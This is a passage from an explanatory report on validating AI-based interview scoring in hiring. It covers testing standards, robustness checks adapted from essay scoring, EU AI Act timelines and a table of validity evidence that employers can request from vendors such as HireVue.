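Professional standards call for more than a convergence figure. The fifth edition of SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), an official statement of the American Psychological Association, is meant to be consistent with the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The *Standards* list five sources of validity evidence: content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences. HireVue's report gives the least evidence on response processes, which here means what the model responds to in an answer. This evidence bears most directly on contamination, and Liff and colleagues list it as future work.

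Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, turn testing standards into checks that a developer can run. They split each text in half and compare the two scores. When they add ten random typing errors, the new scores should correlate above .90 with the originals, and when they add 50, scores should drop. They also compare the scores with human ratings, overall and by subgroup.

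These checks need adapting for interviews. Splitting an answer about adaptability could put the change the candidate faced in one half and their new plan in the other, so answers to two questions about the same competency make better halves. Removing a facet is also a better way to deliberately worsen such an answer than adding typing errors.

Current law requires less detail. The EU's AI Act will require risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight for hiring tools, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In the United States, the Title VII duty described earlier still applies, though the EEOC has been moving to rescind the Uniform Guidelines.

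An employer can ask a vendor for the following, whatever the law requires:

| Evidence | Fault it can expose | In HireVue's 2024 report? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the competency, its facets and what it excludes | Both | Mostly; no list of exclusions |
| Expert judgments of the predictors, not only the definitions | Both | No |
| Reliability of the ratings, for the number of raters actually used | Deficiency | Yes |
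| Correlations of scores and ratings with answer length and transcription errors | Contamination | No |
| Scores before and after irrelevant edits | Contamination | No |
| Scores before and after removing each facet | Deficiency | No |
| Each score's correlation with human ratings of every competency | Contamination | No |
| Convergence on new questions, with raters from outside the company | Contamination | No |
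| Group gaps with and without any training penalty, and errors by group | Both | Gaps only, with the penalty |
| Job outcomes for each competency, with and without human ratings | Deficiency | Outcomes only, mostly for combined scores |

If a vendor will supply only one missing item, the edited answers are the best choice. They need no new applicants or job outcomes, can expose both contamination and deficiency, and do not depend on the raters being correct.
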